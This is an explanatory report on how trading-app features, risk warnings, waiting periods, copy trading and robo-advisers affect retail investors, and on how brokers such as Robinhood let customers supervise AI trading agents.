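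Notifications can also affect how much risk people take. In *Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking*, Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2020) used trading records from a broker that sent customers standardised push messages about stocks. They compared changes in trading between investors who had received a message and those who had not, and found that the messages increased risk-taking. Trades that followed a message had leverage 19 percentage points higher on average than other trades, according to the Ontario Securities Commission's summary of the study. Leverage means taking a position larger than one's own stake, which magnifies gains and losses.

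The effect on leverage was strongest among younger, male and less experienced investors, but in the FCA's experiment notifications increased women's trading more than men's. These findings can both be right, because the first concerns leverage and the second concerns the number of trades. A broker that wants to know which customers a notification puts at risk would have to check both measures.

### Large losses in 176,000 investors' records

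The FCA also collected records from several of the largest trading apps in the UK, because an experiment with stakes of 50p can't show what happens to people's savings. In *Playing the market*, Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2025) analysed 176,159 investors who had held more than £100 at some point. They sorted the apps by how many engagement features each had, such as leaderboards, frequent notifications or preset investment amounts. Apps with five or more counted as high, two to four as medium, and one or none as low.

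The records cover seven months between November 2021 and November 2022. In those months, 10% of investors on high-feature apps had a "large loss", compared with 7% on low-feature apps and 4% on medium-feature apps. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender and how long people had held their accounts, large losses were 4.8 percentage points more common on high-feature apps than on low-feature ones.

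A large loss here means a realised loss of more than 2% of the investor's net income over the same period. The researchers estimated income from credit records, which they could match to about 107,000 of the investors. At the median income of £36,477 a year, the threshold is £426 over the seven months. A loss was realised only when the investor sold or closed the investment, so a stock that had fallen by half did not count if the investor still held it.

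Because the threshold was tied to income, and portfolios differed between the apps much more than incomes did, users of some apps had to lose a much larger share of their portfolio to reach it. The median investor's portfolio peaked at £13,348 on low-feature apps, £1,255 on high-feature apps and £852 on medium-feature apps. Based on these medians and the median incomes, someone had to lose roughly 4% of their portfolio to reach the threshold on a low-feature app, 31% on a high-feature app and 47% on a medium-feature app. This difference makes the high rate on high-feature apps more striking. It also helps to explain why medium-feature apps had the lowest rate, which would otherwise count against the idea that more features mean more losses. On investments that people still held, medium-feature apps did worst, with returns 12.7 percentage points of income below those on low-feature apps.

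The account records do not show that the features caused the losses, because these investors chose their own apps, whereas the experiment assigned features at random. Investors on high-feature apps were younger and earned less than those on low-feature apps. They were also more likely to be in financial distress, such as being at least 90 days behind on a debt (5.1%, compared with 1.9% on low-feature apps). The two groups may also have differed in ways the records don't capture, such as appetite for risk.

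The apps also sold different products, and this difference mattered most. In this sample, only high-feature apps offered cryptocurrencies or contracts for difference (CFDs). In a CFD, the customer and the broker settle the change in an asset's price without the customer owning the asset. Customers usually trade CFDs with leverage. The median CFD position was ten times the customer's stake, and 40% of positions were at least 20 times the stake, so a 5% price move against the customer could wipe out the stake. Cryptocurrencies performed poorly during the months the records cover.

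When the researchers also controlled for whether someone had used either product, the gap in large losses between high- and low-feature apps shrank from 4.8 percentage points to 0.8. Using CFDs was associated with a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of a large loss.

Whether the features did harm or CFDs alone were to blame depends on why people traded CFDs. If the features tempted them into it, the CFD losses are part of the harm the features did, and allowing for CFDs wrongly removes that harm from the estimate. If people who already wanted CFDs picked the apps that sold them, and these apps happened to have many features, 0.8 is closer to the truth. The records fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require an app that offers CFDs but has few features.

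The records fit the experiment's finding that users can pay close attention without exercising good judgment. The median user of a high-feature app opened it 20 times a month and spent 44 minutes on it, compared with six times and 12 minutes on low-feature apps. This greater attention did not come with fewer large losses, though people with riskier investments also have more reason to watch them.

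Heavy trading was associated with large losses whatever the product. Gathergood and colleagues counted how many of eight warning signs, adapted from research on problem gambling, each investor showed. The signs included day trading, regular trading at night and averaging more than one trade a day. Only 0.35% of investors showed five or more, but they were 64 percentage points more likely to have a large loss than those who showed none. Part of this difference arises because people who trade constantly realise more of their gains and losses.

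Brokers could use such signs to spot customers in trouble, but an AI agent would make them harder to interpret. An agent can trade at 3 a.m. or several times a day while its owner is asleep or calm. This suggests that a broker would need to separate the agent's trades from the customer's own before it could learn anything about the customer from these patterns.

Brokers are well placed to measure what their features do, because they could show a feature to a random half of their customers and compare the two halves' losses a few months later. The FCA asked the firms in its sample for results from tests like this, and none had run any by the end of 2022. In 2023 the FCA introduced its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Gamification Revisited*, a follow-up to the 2022 report, encourages trading platforms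 to run such tests.

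## Risk warnings and waiting periods for high-risk investments

Before a UK firm can sell crypto to a new retail customer, it must warn them twice, ask about their finances, test their knowledge and make them wait at least 24 hours. The FCA tested versions of several of these steps in online experiments before it settled the rules. Clear information improved people's understanding of the risks, while tick boxes had little effect. Asking people to type in evidence that they qualified for a restricted product cut the number who applied by about a third. None of the experiments tested the 24-hour wait or involved an AI agent, so any conclusions about AI agents are inferences.

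### A first purchase, step by step

The FCA set out the rules in *Strengthening our financial promotion rules for high-risk investments* (2022) and extended them to crypto in October 2023. Someone buying £500 of Bitcoin for the first time now goes through roughly these steps.

1. **The standard warning.** The suggested wording begins "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest", according to Compliance Monitor's *FCA imposes warning labels on crypto's "very poor-quality" promotions*. It adds that customers should not expect protection if something goes wrong, and links to a two-minute explanation.
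2. **The personalised warning.** The customer asks to see a direct offer, meaning one they can act on. Before showing it, the firm must warn them again, this time by name, and give them equally prominent options to continue or leave.
3. **Client categorisation.** The customer declares which kind of investor they are and why. Most people would be "restricted" investors, who agree to put no more than 10% of their net assets into high-risk investments. Wealthy people and those with a certificate of expertise have their own categories. The firm must check that the stated reasons are sufficient but need not verify them, as Capital Law's *New rules on financial promotion of high-risk investments* explains.
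4. **The appropriateness test.** The firm checks that the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. Someone who fails can't buy, and after two failures in a row they must wait at least 24 hours to try again.
5. **The 24-hour wait.** The clock starts when the customer asks to see the offer, so the third and fourth steps can take place while it runs. At the end, the firm must ask whether they want to continue or leave.

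The personalised warning and the wait apply only to people investing with a firm for the first time, according to A&O Shearman's *Stricter UK Financial Promotion Rules Going Ahead*. A customer who starts with £20 and invests £20,000 with the same firm a month later doesn't have to wait again.

A risk warning gives customers information, but they can ignore it. A test requires them to show that they understood the warning, so it can catch those who clicked past it. Customers who pass may still be buying in a rush of excitement, which a waiting period is meant to prevent. However, they learn nothing from the wait unless they use the time to find out more.

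### Rewording the warning

The FCA's first experiment compared the old standard phrase, "Your capital is at risk", with blunter alternatives. In *Going beyond ‘capital at risk’*, Delias, Farghly and colleagues (2022) showed 14,250 people two mock investment adverts. One was always for stocks and carried the old phrase in small print. The other was for crowdfunding or crypto, and its warning varied at random.

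The new warnings appeared in large type on a red background and said that investors could lose all their money and were unlikely to be protected. Some added an appeal to fear, a suggestion to diversify, or a note on how few people own such investments. People who saw any of these warnings were 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to answer each question about the risks correctly, and the additions made no clear difference. Printing the old phrase in large type on red improved comprehension a little for crowdfunding and not at all for crypto, so most of the improvement came from the content of the new warnings.

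The experiment also asked people to advise a friend who had saved £16,000 towards a house deposit and hoped to buy within a couple of years. Crypto is a poor place for money needed that soon. People who saw the old crypto warning suggested putting an average of £1,608 into crypto, and the new warnings cut this by £423 to £522. Even with the most effective warnings, over 60% of participants recommended that the friend put something into the high-risk investment. Many people apparently understood that the friend could lose everything invested but thought a small bet was fine. That view is defensible for some savers but less so for this friend.

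When a crowdfunding advert carried a new warning, participants saw ordinary stocks as less risky, even though the stocks advert had not changed. The share who rated stocks at least 6 out of 10 for risk fell from 59% to as low as 46%. Participants also became more likely to say that only the high-risk advert had carried a warning. Delias and colleagues note that earlier FCA research found no such effect, and that showing people just two products may have exaggerated the contrast. If the effect does occur in brokerage apps, a red warning on fully automatic trading could make an agent that asks for approval seem safer than it is.

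### Tick boxes, typing and a short delay

Farghly, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Pausing, reading, and reflecting*, tested whether making people do something with a warning improves on letting them read it. Their 4,008 participants imagined investing £200 through a crowdfunding website. The control group saw a standard page. The other four groups saw short questions and answers about the main risks, and three of those groups also had a task:

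- One had to tick boxes confirming that they could lose everything and had no protection.
- Another had to type in how much they were prepared to lose, and that they understood they had no protection.
- The last group did the same typing and then got a pop-up that addressed them by name, with a large button leading to more information.

The questions and answers alone made people 8.3 percentage points more likely to answer a comprehension question correctly, from a starting point of about 55%. Neither the boxes nor the typing significantly improved on that. The pop-up brought the total gain to 14.1 points, apparently because it got more people to open the extra information. About 59% of that group opened it, compared with 12% of the control group. (The people who chose to read more may also have been more attentive to begin with.)

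People who had to tick boxes were less likely to open the extra information than people who saw the same page without boxes. Perhaps ticking a box that says "I understand" makes people feel they have dealt with the matter, though Farghly and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The result should still worry anyone who plans to make users tick a box before an agent starts trading.

The pop-up is also the closest match in these experiments to the personalised warning that the FCA later required. However, participants saw the pop-up after making their investment decision, whereas the FCA's rule requires the warning before the offer.

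Friction had a much larger effect when people had to declare themselves eligible. In *To certify or not to certify*, Gilchrist, Hayes and colleagues (2022) offered 8,094 people the chance to invest in a risky property bond that could pay ten times their stake, provided they declared that they were wealthy or experienced enough. In the control group, 53% said they qualified, compared with 16% who qualified in a survey of a separate group that had no such incentive.

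Each version of the form kept the features of the one before and added another.

| What the form added | Share who declared themselves eligible |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 53% |
| Tick boxes for each criterion | 47% |
| A field to type in evidence, such as income | 34% |
| Simpler text | 34% |
| A 15-second delay | 33% |
| A page of risks to accept | 37% |

*Approximate figures, from the effects that Gilchrist and colleagues report. People who dropped out count as not declaring themselves eligible.*

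The evidence field accounted for most of the effect, and nothing after it made a significant difference. This is weak evidence against delays in general, because the delay lasted only 15 seconds, which is too short to ask a friend or sleep on a decision, and it came after the form had already deterred many people.

Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments*, suggest that the evidence field probably worked less by teaching people the rules than by making lying less comfortable or the form more trouble to complete. The form rejected incomes that were too low to qualify, and among the groups that had to give evidence, 6.5% later reported an income above £72,000, compared with 2.5% in the survey group. Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues suspect that some participants still invented an income to get through and then repeated it when asked later.

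Part of the evidence requirement's apparent success also came from people giving up. About 23% of those who had to type in evidence left before the end, compared with 7.5% of the control group. Among people who finished, the share declaring themselves eligible fell from roughly 57% to 44%, a smaller drop than the table suggests. The reduction would disappear if everyone who left the evidence version would have declared themselves eligible and nobody who left the control version would have. This assumption is extreme, but the data don't rule it out.

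### How crypto firms applied the rules

The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) reviewed a sample of crypto firms. Every firm made new customers wait at least 24 hours. Several left out a clear choice at the end between continuing and leaving, or gave one option more prominence. Some accepted deposits during the wait without explaining that customers who changed their minds would pay a fee to withdraw their money.

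Firms did worse at finding out what customers knew. Some multiple-choice tests included absurd wrong answers. In others, "all of the above" was right whenever it appeared, or the right answer was always noticeably longer than the rest. Some firms gave customers marks for saying they knew a lot. When a customer entered a figure on the categorisation form that didn't qualify, some firms showed a message encouraging them to change it and kept no record of the original.

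Small flaws of this kind can make a test almost useless. Suppose a test has ten questions with three plausible answers each, and the pass mark is eight. Someone who guesses will pass about once in 300 attempts. If one answer to each question is obviously wrong, someone who guesses between the other two will pass about once in 18 attempts. If the longest answer is always right, anyone who notices will pass every time.

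The wait is easier to enforce than the test because anyone can check whether 24 hours have passed. Whether the test measures understanding depends on its questions, and the firm that writes them earns money when customers pass. Some trading app firms have struggled with this too, as crypto firms have. The FCA reviewed 12 of them and found that some had strong checks on customers' understanding of high-risk investments, while others had inadequate ones.

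The better crypto firms drew one question from each topic, so that every customer was asked about the main risks. One firm had separate tests for two types of asset, and customers could buy only the type whose test they had passed. The FCA also praised firms that measured where customers hesitated or got stuck, and one of them used this data to find and fix misleading wording. The FCA's review does not report how many customers failed the test or left during the waiting period. Even a high drop-out rate would be hard to interpret without knowing who left and what they did with their money.

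### Loss percentages and leverage limits

Sellers of CFDs, the leveraged products behind many of the large losses on UK trading apps, must give a more specific warning. In August 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, began requiring each seller to state what percentage of its retail accounts lose money on CFDs. ESMA cited national studies in which 74% to 89% of retail accounts lost money. The FCA adopted similar rules for the UK in 2019.

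The percentage of accounts that lose money shows people how common losses are, unlike the warning "you could lose all your money", and lets them compare firms. It doesn't show how large the losses are, because an account down £5 counts the same as one down £5,000.

It is hard to tell how much the percentage helps, because ESMA capped leverage at the same time. The caps ranged from 30 times the customer's stake for major currencies to twice the stake for crypto. A customer trading at 100 times their stake loses all of it if the price moves 1% against them. At 30 times, it takes a move of about 3.3%, and at twice the stake, 50%. If customers lost less after August 2018, the caps alone could explain it.

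The published loss percentages can't show whether the warning works either, because they cover only people who traded despite it. If the warning deterred half of all potential customers, and those people would have lost money as often as everyone else, the percentage would stay the same even though the warning had prevented many people from losing money.

None of the FCA's three experiments tested a loss percentage. The closest was the warning about how few UK adults own the investment, which had no clear advantage over the plain version. A loss rate might work better because it is more relevant to a buyer than a popularity figure. A randomised test could check this if the leverage limits were the same for everyone.

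Brokers could publish a similar figure for accounts run by AI agents. In a rising market, most of those accounts would make money even with a poor agent, so users would learn more from the share that did worse than an index fund.

### When friction becomes sludge

Behavioural researchers call friction "sludge" when it keeps people from doing what they want to do, as when a company hides its cancellation form. Farghly and colleagues draw on behavioural scientist Dilip Soman's theory that useful friction adds a small effort at the moment of action without making information harder to find or understand. In one field experiment they cite, bank customers who opted in got a phone message when their credit card spending passed a set amount, and had to dismiss it to keep spending. They spent less, though the results were preliminary.

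A 24-hour delay that helps one customer can be needless friction, or "sludge", for another who has already researched the investment for six months. A long-term investor loses little by waiting, since £1,000 expected to grow by 7% a year gains about 19p a day on average. But waiting a day to sell could be ruinous in a crash, so the case for delaying purchases doesn't extend to sales or to stopping an agent.

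Forms can impose a more serious burden. In the self-certification experiment, each error on the form was associated with a 5.3-point lower chance of finishing. Such a form filters out people who struggle with forms as well as those who don't qualify. Hayes and colleagues argue that dropping out could be good for some people, since someone who finds the checks too tiresome is probably not in the mood to think hard about a risky investment. They acknowledge that they don't know how many of those who dropped out were eligible.

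The crypto industry has raised a different objection. In a response quoted by FF News, it accepted a cooling-off period in principle but questioned the proposed length and asked for evidence to support it. It also warned that the policy as a whole might encourage unauthorised firms to operate from abroad. The request for evidence was fair, because the FCA's experiments show that friction can change behaviour but not that 24 hours is better than six hours or a week. In a survey reported by The Independent, 40% of respondents said they had regretted buying hyped investments. This supports a pause only indirectly, since a day's wait might not have changed their minds.

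Requiring a wait only for first use or large commitments answers much of the objection that delays burden customers. If only the first purchase triggers a wait, a customer who buys every month for five years waits once in 60 purchases. Fewer prompts also make customers less likely to start ignoring them. But first-time customers have the least experience to reflect on while they wait. A rule based on size would delay a returning customer who invests £20,000, though they could avoid the wait by splitting the money into smaller purchases unless the firm added those up.

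### Switching on an agent

A customer who switches on an AI agent may authorise hundreds of trades with one decision. More depends on that decision than on any single purchase, and a wait at that point adds very little time per trade. By inference from the UK rules, the natural place for a delay is therefore when the customer switches on the agent. A delay before every order would defeat the purpose of having one.

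The FCA's results give little reason to expect much from a box that says "I understand the agent may lose money". In the crowdfunding experiment, asking people to type the amount they were prepared to lose did no better. A restricted investor's 10% limit depends on the investor's own declaration, but a broker could enforce the amount a user types by making it a hard limit on what the agent can spend.

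An appropriateness test could also be much more specific for an agent than for an asset. Before activating the ROAR instruction, for example, the broker could ask the user how much the agent will spend if the price stays 2% down until the market closes. A user who answers $100, when the agent's plan would spend $2,600, would find the mistake before the agent spends any money. No one in this evidence appears to have tried such a question with agent users, and it would work only if the broker took the correct answer from the plan the agent will actually follow. The broker also shouldn't make the correct answer the longest option.

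An idle 24-hour waiting period transfers less well to AI agents. Someone about to buy Bitcoin can spend the day reading about it, but an agent's user most needs to know how the agent will interpret their instructions, which they can't look up. They would learn more from seeing the results of a day of simulated trades by the agent, or from a trial period like the one Interactive Brokers requires before an agent can trade on its own.

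The experiments also do not show that a warning helps people notice a bad trade months later, which an agent's user might need to do. Participants answered the comprehension questions only once, within minutes of reading the information.

The UK steps also depend on what the customer buys. They don't apply to products outside the high-risk restrictions, which the FCA's *Risk warnings for mainstream investments* covers. An agent that bought only ordinary listed shares could trade all day without triggering any of the steps, even if its strategy was far riskier than a single small purchase of Bitcoin. A user can also change an agent's mandate with one sentence. If the wait applied only when they first opened the account, they could start with a cautious plan to buy an index fund each month and switch the next day to trading shares in volatile small companies without another wait. To prevent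 this, a broker would have to treat a large change in the mandate as a first use.

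## Copy trading and robo-advisers before language models

Retail users could hand over investment decisions with a click or two before AI agents existed. In copy trading, a user's account automatically mirrors another investor's trades. A robo-adviser is software that invests by fixed rules, usually based on the user's answers to a short questionnaire. In laboratory experiments, people who could copy a successful trader took more risk than those who could not, though some of this difference may have existed at the start of the experiments. In studies of two robo-advising tools, users logged in to their accounts more often after they began using the tool, but neither study shows what they looked at. None of these systems used a language model, so the results apply to AI agents only by inference.

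### What the user hands over

A copy trader picks a "leader" from a platform's rankings and sets aside money to follow them. If a leader with $50,000 puts $5,000 into a stock, a user following with $1,000 buys $100 of it at the same moment. The user can stop copying at any time, and the platform then sells the copied positions at the current price. Until then, the leader makes every decision and can change strategy without asking.

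Platforms usually reward leaders for being copied. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) reports that ZuluTrade paid leaders a commission on their copiers' trades, which gave them a reason to let others see and copy their trades. On eToro, only about 2,400 of 194,000 ranked investors had any copiers in May 2018, and the most popular 5% of those leaders accounted for 93% of all copying. A popular leader's mistake could therefore affect thousands of accounts at once.

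A typical robo-adviser asks about age, goals and tolerance for losses, then assigns the user a portfolio. Suppose it puts $10,000 into 60% stocks and 40% bonds. If stocks rise by 20% and bonds stay flat, stocks make up 64% of the portfolio, so the software sells $480 of them to get back to 60%. The user may not know why the software chose 60%, but can easily check whether it has kept to that figure.

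### A ranking list and a copy button

Apesteguia and colleagues tested copy trading on 176 students in Heidelberg. Each student chose one of four assets, held it for 40 periods unless they sold earlier, and later chose among the four again. The riskiest asset's price rose by 10% or fell by 3% each period with equal odds, but it also had a 4% chance each period of crashing permanently to half its starting price. Holding it for all 40 periods carried about an 80% chance of a crash and an average final value of 118 tokens from a starting price of 100, compared with 122 for a much steadier asset.

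Before the second choice, one group saw a ranking of 80 other participants by their first-round profits. Another group saw the same ranking with a "Copy" button beside each entry. Anyone who pressed it received whatever the copied person had earned in the second round. The 80 people in the ranking were the comparison group and saw no ranking themselves.

| Group | Chose the riskiest asset, round 1 | Round 2 |
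|---|---|---|
| No ranking (80 people) | 15.0% | 32.5% |
| Ranking only (48) | 22.9% | 47.9% |
| Ranking and copy button (48) | 31.3% | 64.6% |

*Calculated from the paper and its online appendix (2019). The last figure includes people who copied someone who had chosen the riskiest asset in round 1.*

In round 2, people with the copy button were twice as likely to choose the riskiest asset as people who saw no ranking. Apesteguia and colleagues conclude that copy trading leads to excessive risk-taking. But about half of the gap between the two groups already existed in round 1, before anyone had seen a ranking. This could be chance, or people may have been influenced by instructions that mentioned a coming ranking or copy button. From round 1 to round 2, the share choosing the riskiest asset rose by 17.5 percentage points without a ranking, 25 with a ranking, and 33 with both a ranking and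 the copy button. These increases still suggest that the ranking and the button encouraged risk-taking, but by less than the round 2 figures alone imply.

The copy button also seems to have led people to read less of the ranking, which showed five people at a time, starting with the highest earners. Of the 48 people with a copy button, 14 never looked past the first five, compared with 2 of the 48 who saw the ranking alone. A ranking by profit puts lucky risk-takers at the top and unlucky ones much further down, so people who stopped early didn't see the worst results of the riskiest asset.

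Seventeen people pressed the copy button, and 12 of them copied the top earner. People who had been more cautious in an earlier test of risk attitudes were more likely to copy, although 17 copiers are too few to say much about who copies. In the second round, the top earner switched to a much safer asset and did well. Copiers had apparently picked this person because a risky strategy had succeeded, but they got a different strategy, and a copier who checked only the profit would not have noticed the change.

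*Gamification and Copy Trading in Finance* (Broihanne, 2023), a study for France's financial regulator, the AMF, also found that people took more risk when they could copy others. Students in Strasbourg divided €22 between a safe account and a risky asset over 16 rounds. The risky asset was equally likely to gain 6% or lose 4% each round. After every four rounds, 49 of the students learned who had performed best and could copy that person automatically for the next four.

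These students invested an average of 66% of their money in the risky asset once they had the option to copy, compared with 47% in a group of 53 who never had it. They had already invested more during the first four rounds, 56% against 50%. Allowing for that difference reduces the apparent effect from 19 percentage points to about 12. The results are preliminary. The extra risk was also not clearly a mistake, because the risky asset gained 1% a round on average while the safe account earned nothing.

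Only about a fifth of the students chose to copy each time, but even those who didn't copy took more risk than the comparison group. Seeing the top performer may matter as much as being able to copy them. Broihanne's experiment can't separate the two effects, because no group saw the top performer without having the option to copy. The Heidelberg experiment included such a group, and its results suggest that both matter.

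Occasional large losses are also harder to notice among frequent gains. Apesteguia and colleagues cite research on eToro in which copied trades made money more often than ordinary trades, but their losses were typically larger. A user who checked a few copied trades would probably see mostly gains.

### One click, many trades

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studies a robo-advising tool that a brokerage firm introduced in India in July 2015. The tool had no questionnaire. It loaded the stocks a customer already owned, used three years of prices to calculate a mix with a better balance of risk and return, and could add stocks from a list of up to 15. The customer then saw the proposal and could approve all the trades with one click, an early form of plan approval.

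D'Acunto and colleagues suggest this is why the tool could succeed where human advisers often fail. A customer who has to approve each trade separately may question every stock and end up doing nothing.

The benefits went mainly to customers whose money had been in very few stocks. Those with one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Customers who already held more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer, paid more in trading fees and earned no better returns. Rossi similarly found in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising* that the clients who gained most from a Vanguard advice service included those with little investment experience.

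Across all users, monthly trading fees rose by about 15%. Users logged in on about eleven days a month, up from about ten, and logins rose in every group, including those that had not gained from the tool. Users' tendency to sell winning stocks while holding on to losing ones fell by about 30%, though some of that improvement may reflect trades the tool selected for them.

These results compare the same customers before and after they used the tool, but someone who tries a new tool may have been about to trade more anyway. So D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the firm's advisers phoned customers to promote the tool, and compared customers who answered and used it during the call with customers who didn't pick up. The increases in trading and logins still appeared, but the average fall in portfolio risk did not. This comparison still isn't fully fair, because the group of users excludes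 people who answered but weren't interested in the tool.

Users logged in more often, which is encouraging for oversight but does not show that they were supervising the tool. The median user used it only once, so there was little left to supervise. Users may have logged in to check their new stocks or to trade more on their own.

### Good and bad suggestions in Ontario

Users' ability to tell good advice from bad matters more for oversight than how often they log in. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) describes an experiment for the Ontario Securities Commission in which 7,771 Canadians divided an imaginary $20,000 among stocks, bonds and cash. Most of them first received a suggestion from a human, a human using an AI tool, or an AI tool alone. The suggestion was either sound or clearly unsuitable. For a cautious investor, a sound suggestion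 might be to put 20% into stocks, and an unsuitable one 75%.

People followed the AI's suggestions about as closely as the human's. They followed the human with an AI tool slightly more closely than the human alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. People stayed much closer to sound suggestions than to unsuitable ones, and the study detected no effect of the source on this gap. The reported gap is 74%, but it is based on squared deviations, so people given sound suggestions ended up roughly half as far from them as people given unsuitable ones did from theirs.

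The first version of the experiment had produced the opposite result, which makes this one less reassuring about oversight. Participants there followed the unsuitable suggestions more closely than the sound ones. The unsuitable suggestions put 20% into cash, against 5% in the sound ones, and participants preferred to hold about 20% in cash regardless of the suggestion. The researchers then set cash at 5% in both and collected new data for the unsuitable suggestions three months later.

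People therefore seem to accept advice partly because it matches what they would have done without it. That makes the later result harder to interpret, since a cautious person might reject a portfolio of 75% stocks out of habit, without judging whether the advice was good. This tendency suggests that users would be quicker to stop an agent that proposes something they dislike than one that proposes a bad trade they already wanted to make. They might give very little scrutiny to an agent that suggests a widely discussed stock.

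The experiment also differs from using an agent in a real account. Participants risked no money of their own and couldn't question the adviser. The Ontario Securities Commission points out that Canadian rules don't allow firms to give recommendations from AI without human oversight, so the AI-only version tested a service that firms could not legally offer local investors.

### Small adjustments and the feeling of control

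People are often reluctant to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if they would make worse ones themselves. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that letting people slightly change the algorithm's answers makes them much more willing to use it.

Participants predicted real high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could rely on their own judgment or use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In a first study of 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its answers unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could move each answer by up to 10 percentiles.

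A second study, with 816 people, varied how much they could change.

| Largest change allowed to each prediction | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

*From Dietvorst and colleagues' second study.*

Letting people adjust each prediction by up to 2 percentiles had almost the same effect as letting them adjust it by up to 10, even though the smaller limit gave them very little influence on the result. Moving every prediction the full 2 percentiles in the right direction would have reduced the average error only from 17.5 to about 15.5. In practice, people with this limit moved the predictions by 1.3 percentiles on average.

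The adjustment therefore gave people mostly a feeling of control. It still helped, because it led them to use a model that predicted better than they did, so they made smaller errors. The same option would be harmful if it led people to use a bad model. Public evidence does not show that AI trading agents invest better than their users, so getting users to accept an agent's decisions isn't a benefit in itself.

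An adjustment gives users real control only if it can change the outcome that matters. For example, an app might let the user trim each of the 26 mistaken ROAR purchases from $100 to $98. The user would make 26 choices and still spend $2,548. If the app instead let the user change the instruction to "at most once a day", that one edit would save $2,500.

A feeling of control may also make people less watchful. In their third study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could modify the model's predictions were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe the model was better than they were. If users of an adjustable agent react the same way, they might trust it more without any new evidence that it works. The study didn't measure whether people then checked the model less.

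### Alerts and a real veto

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) studied a robo-adviser that gave employees in France full control over what it did with their savings. The employees were in workplace savings plans run by Amundi, an asset manager that also employs Brière. The software asked each user about their age, attitude to risk, financial knowledge and how long they planned to invest, then proposed a mix of funds. If the portfolio later drifted too far from that mix, the software emailed the user, who decided whether to act.

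Users logged in about 0.3 more times a month, compared with an average of one, and the increase continued after the sign-up period. When an alert went out, the share of the portfolio in stocks was on average 6.2 percentage points from its target, and the alert reduced this gap by 4.6 points.

Bianchi and Brière then calculated how much users would have earned if the software had made the changes without asking for approval. On average, they would have earned only about 0.025% more a year, or roughly €3 on the median savings plan. However, users were less likely to follow the advice when markets fell in late 2018 and early 2020.

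The users had volunteered, which limits how far these findings apply. About 190,000 people began signing up and fewer than 15,000 finished. Bianchi and Brière compared those who finished with those who dropped out, but people who complete a long sign-up may care more about their savings.

Requiring approval had little downside partly because these users held funds for years and received only occasional alerts, so waiting a few days for an answer rarely mattered. An agent that trades several times a day would need answers much faster and more often. The study also measured how closely people followed generally sound advice, so it can't show whether they would have vetoed bad advice.

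### From a questionnaire to a sentence

Delegation seems to have reduced checking before the decision and increased it afterwards. The copy button led people to read less of the record before they chose, while users of both robo-advising tools logged in more after the decision. A user of an AI agent might likewise check the account often without having examined the mandate closely.

A language model agent also makes it harder to know what to check. The French software could send an alert because it had a target and could measure how far the portfolio had moved from it. An instruction such as "buy promising technology companies, but be careful" contains no target. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a purchase follows it, and neither the broker's system nor the user can easily measure how far the agent has departed from it.

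A robo-adviser with fixed rules gives the same answer every time it gets the same information. A language model may interpret the same sentence differently on another day, or after the developer updates it, so a run of sensible trades is weaker evidence that the next one will be sensible. In this respect, a language model is more like the copied trader in Heidelberg who switched assets, whose copiers relied on a record of decisions made under a different strategy. Fixing the plan once the user approves it, as Public does, removes much of this variation.

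Open-ended instructions also let users state needs that a questionnaire may have no place for. A user can tell an agent "I need this money for a house deposit in March" and ask how that would change the plan. Users can change what an agent does by far more than two percentiles, which can give them real control if they understand what the change will do.

Brokers could make such instructions easier to supervise by asking users for at least one number that the system can check, such as a maximum of 10% of the account in any one company. The system could then alert the user when the agent approached the limit or, if the user preferred, block orders that would exceed it. The French results suggest that many people would respond to these alerts, but perhaps less reliably when prices are falling, so a limit that matters most in a crash would be safer if it blocked orders.

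## Robinhood's accounts for AI agents, 2026

Robinhood opened its accounts to customers' own AI agents on May 27, 2026, and four months later announced an agent that customers could set up inside its app. The newer version takes much less technical skill to set up, and its agent asks for approval of each trade unless the user changes that setting. In both versions, the agent uses a separate account, which limits losses even if the user pays no attention. Most of the other controls work only if the user reads a notification, answers a request or presses a button. Robinhood has published how many customers opened accounts, but not how often they do any of those things.

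### From a desktop connection to a few taps

Customers who use the May version bring an agent from another company. Robinhood's help page takes them through roughly these steps:

1. Choose an outside AI service, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok.
2. Connect it to Robinhood. In Claude's desktop app, this means pasting a web address into the settings. In ChatGPT, the user must first turn on developer mode.
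3. Log in to Robinhood to authorise the agent. This works only on a desktop computer, so someone who starts on a phone has to copy the link and open it in a desktop browser.
4. Open a separate agentic account and put money into it. The customer must already have an ordinary Robinhood account in good standing.
5. Tell the agent what to do, and whether to ask before it trades.

The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside tools and data.

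Robinhood describes three steps for setting up the in-app version: name the agent, open the separate account and choose a model. The set-up also shows the trade approval setting, which is already on. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the model choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The user could then type an instruction as simple as "Buy $200 of Ford stock".

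The desktop steps slowed setup without helping people supervise trades. Users don't learn how an agent will interpret "every time the price decreases" by pasting an address into a settings menu. The steps probably selected people who were comfortable with software, and Robinhood called its May customers "tech-savvy". The three steps in the September announcement remove that filter, so the way early customers used their agents may be a poor guide to how newcomers will. Robinhood also didn't add a test of trading knowledge or a trial period, whereas Interactive Brokers requires ten approved trades before an agent can act alone.

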